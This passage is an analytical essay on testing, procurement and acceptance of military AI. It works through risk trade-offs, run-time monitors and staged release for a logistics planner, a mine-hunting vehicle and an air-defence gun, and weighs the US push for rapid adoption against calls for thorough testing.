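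The rule does not override the law, so a weapon whose users cannot direct it at lawful targets remains unlawful however many lives it saves. In the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, proposes breaking the law of war down into criteria that buyers can verify and excluding any product that fails one. Bidders would earn extra points for qualities such as robustness and traceability.

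Simply adding up gains and losses also hides who bears the losses. The gun protects soldiers at the base, but its worst error kills pilots who gain nothing from it and never agreed to the risk. When the Military Aviation Authority does not certify a drone, it adjusts its scrutiny to the danger the drone poses to other personnel and the public.

The rule does not work when the probability is unknown. If a system might fail in 0.1% of uses or in 5%, depending on what an enemy learns, it could be far above break-even or far below it. Analysts can choose a middle figure, but the result then depends mostly on that choice. JSP 936 says that AI "must not be adopted" when the uncertainty is too great.

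### Choices between yes and no

Officials can often reduce the possible loss more quickly than testers can measure the probability. JSP 936 requires measures that constrain a system's behaviour, and suggests limits on place, time or function. The gun's mechanical stop is a limit on place. Such limits also reduce the benefit. An enemy who learns about the stop will send drones down the air corridor, so the base will need another defence there.

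A run-time monitor is a simpler, separately checked component that watches an AI component and overrides it when it leaves safe limits. The Military Aviation Authority recommends building monitors by conventional methods, and using early machine-learning models that stay fixed after training. The gun's monitor could block fire at anything radar measures as longer than three metres. If the model would wrongly fire at one friendly aircraft in 1,000 and the monitor fails to block one such shot in 100, the combined rate is one in 100,000, but only if the model and monitor do not share a weakness, such as relying on the same radar.

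Monitors can also block valid actions by mistake. One that blocks 5% of valid shots would reduce the share of drones stopped from 80% to 76%. Designers also have to decide what the system should do after a monitor overrides it. Holding fire protects a helicopter but leaves the base open to attack, and a boat that stops may be in another vessel's path, as the US Navy found off California.

Staged release limits how many failures occur before someone notices a flaw. If the gun has an undiscovered fault that appears in 2% of engagements, sending it to 20 bases with 50 engagements each a month would produce about 20 failures in the first month, compared with one at a single base. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) describes a ten-level process that runs from basic research to monitoring in service, with a review, tests and a decision on how to proceed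 after each level. Commanders should set the conditions for the next stage before the current one begins, because lowering them becomes tempting once a unit depends on the system. JSP 936 requires users to withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

All of this depends on the contract. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that standard British contract conditions were written for patents, designs and technical documents, and do not cover training data, model weights or evaluation datasets. It recommends new clauses on data rights, continuity, switching suppliers and supply-chain disclosure. Allenhöfer would also oblige suppliers to cooperate with repeated legal reviews and make any changes the reviews require.

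For the gun, the contract could include the access to data and models that the Pentagon's test manual calls for. It could also bar the supplier from installing an update until it has passed the buyer's secret test set, and require the supplier to keep the previous version ready for use. The price should include retesting, so that a base short of money is not tempted to skip it.

American programme managers may get little help with writing such terms. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, followed a hypothetical AI programme through the planning stage of the Pentagon's software-buying process. The rules supported frequent releases and general cyber security, but gave weak or no direction on how to manage training data, trace a model's origins, decide when to retrain it or deal with drift. Additional guidance filled some of these gaps,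 but programme offices had to find and interpret it themselves.

### Decisions on the three systems

The logistics planner saves two hours of staff work per plan, and a bad plan that reaches the units wastes 100 hours, so the planner breaks even when 2% of all its plans are bad and reach the units. Suppose 10% of its plans are bad and the staff officer catches nine-tenths of those. Then 1% of all plans are bad and reach the units, and the planner saves a net average of one hour per plan. If the officer grows careless and catches only half of the bad plans, that share rises to 5% and the planner loses a net average of three hours per plan.

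A fairly junior official can accept an AI planner for truck transport, on condition that conventional software checks every plan for overloaded trucks and insufficient fuel. The unit should also insert a bad plan now and then to check whether the officer reviewing the plans is still reading them. When the supplier changes the model, testers rerun a fixed set of past scenarios before the unit uses the new version. A planner that also balanced cargo in aircraft would need a separate acceptance decision.

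The navy accepts the mine-hunting vehicle for the first of two searches on sandy seabeds, and a crewed ship with a different sonar makes the second. If the ship's mistakes are unrelated to the vehicle's, the two together miss about six of the 1,000 practice mines, compared with ten for two crewed searches, and crews do half as much searching. But the combination would miss 50 in 1,000 coated mines, while two crewed searches would miss ten. The navy therefore returns to two crewed searches if anyone finds a coated mine. It does not accept the vehicle for muddy harbours because it has too little evidence of how the vehicle performs there.

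The gun needs two decisions, one for each mode. Suppose 50 drones a year attack the base, each one that gets through kills 0.1 people on average, and existing defences stop half of them. With an operator confirming each shot, the gun raises the share stopped to 80% and saves about 1.5 lives a year. The assurance case supports an upper bound of 0.02 wrongful shots a year. If each would kill four people, that is at most 0.08 deaths a year. A senior official can accept this mode at one base for three months, with the mechanical stop fitted and every engagement recorded.

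Automatic mode might raise the share of drones stopped to 85%, which would save another 0.25 lives a year. But it removes the operator's check, so the limit on wrongful shots rises to 0.1 a year and the limit on deaths to 0.4, an increase of 0.32. The official rejects automatic mode while friendly aircraft are flying. It could still be acceptable during a mass attack if air traffic controllers have closed the surrounding airspace and the gun's link to them is working.

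This comparison is cautious because it weighs upper limits on harm against ordinary estimates of benefit. Another 3,000 clean recordings would halve those limits, and the estimated benefit of automatic mode would then exceed them. The official would still have to resolve the doubt about low-flying helicopters and decide whether aircrews should bear a greater risk to protect the base.

### The dispute over speed

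Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in the Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define alignment, which in AI research usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. It requires officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and to approach risk trade-offs as if the country were at war. NPR reported that Hegseth, in a speech that month, called committee cycles lasting months or years unacceptable. In remarks quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that barriers in areas such as testing are "now treated as operational risks".

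The argument has some merit, because commercial models improve so quickly that a model may be obsolete by the time it is approved after a year of testing. The Department of the Navy has adopted the same position in its own strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The strategy's main measure is the time between collecting new data and acting on it.

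However, the claim cannot be right as a general rule, because whether delay does more harm than failure depends on the system, and differs even between two modes of the same gun. Hegseth's strategy does not estimate either harm. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability or performance. That is a little unfair, because the strategy also requires measures of "mission impact". But its unclassified text does not require any measure of how often systems fail, and high usage can be a sign that people have stopped checking.

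Helsing's *Software-defined assurance* (2024), a white paper from a company that sells military AI, makes a more detailed case for speed. It objects to approving a system once and then leaving it until an upgrade perhaps ten years later. Helsing wants assurance to be continuous. Developers would get approval for one context of use, field the system there, record how it performs and extend the approval as new contexts become relevant. Software would automatically retest each update and block any that failed. Armed forces would weigh speed against reliability openly, instead of applying full peacetime rules until a war starts and then dropping them.

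Helsing would profit from faster approvals, but much of its proposal is sound. It resembles staged release, and the customer would own the test data and simulations, so a supplier could not control the tests of its own product. Helsing also accepts that a safety mechanism for stored fuel benefits more from an established standard than from rapid updates. The weakest part is the claim that only the cost of computing limits how much and how often software can be tested. More computing cannot supply recordings of a drone that nobody has seen, or show whether a tired crew will notice a wrong label.

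Kapusta and colleagues come closest to a reply from testers. They also want AI in service sooner, but would save time by removing duplicated work. Separate offices for safety, security and law often make developers repeat tests or write slightly different reports on the same results. If everyone agreed at the start on the claims and the evidence needed to support them, one set of tests could serve all of these offices. That is plausible, but Kapusta and colleagues report no trial of the method and acknowledge that it needs more detail before programmes can use it. They also insist that a system stays approved only as long as someone keeps monitoring and reassessing it.

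Allenhöfer's legal argument also supports early work, because engineers choose the training data, the software design and the means of human oversight long before delivery, and changing them later is expensive. Allenhöfer would require a new legal review whenever an update changes a weapon beyond a threshold, but unless someone defines that threshold, the rule has the same gap as the American directive.

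Netta Goussac of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that ready-made AI products arrive sooner but give armed forces less control over design and testing. Letting individual units buy AI reduces paperwork, but may mean that nobody who understands the technology examines the seller's claims. Goussac therefore wants rigorous, independent testing before purchase. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) adds that drift, poor performance in new conditions and pressure not to challenge a machine's mistakes can all occur under existing forms of human oversight.

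Helsing and the testers both want shorter delays between updates, and their proposals are compatible if the buyer controls the tests and can refuse an update. The Pentagon's target of deploying new commercial models within 30 days of release is harder to reconcile with the critics' demands. Thirty days is enough to rerun the planner's past scenarios and have officers grade the results, but probably not to repeat the gun's live trials, test its crews with planted errors and have a hostile team look for ways to get past it.
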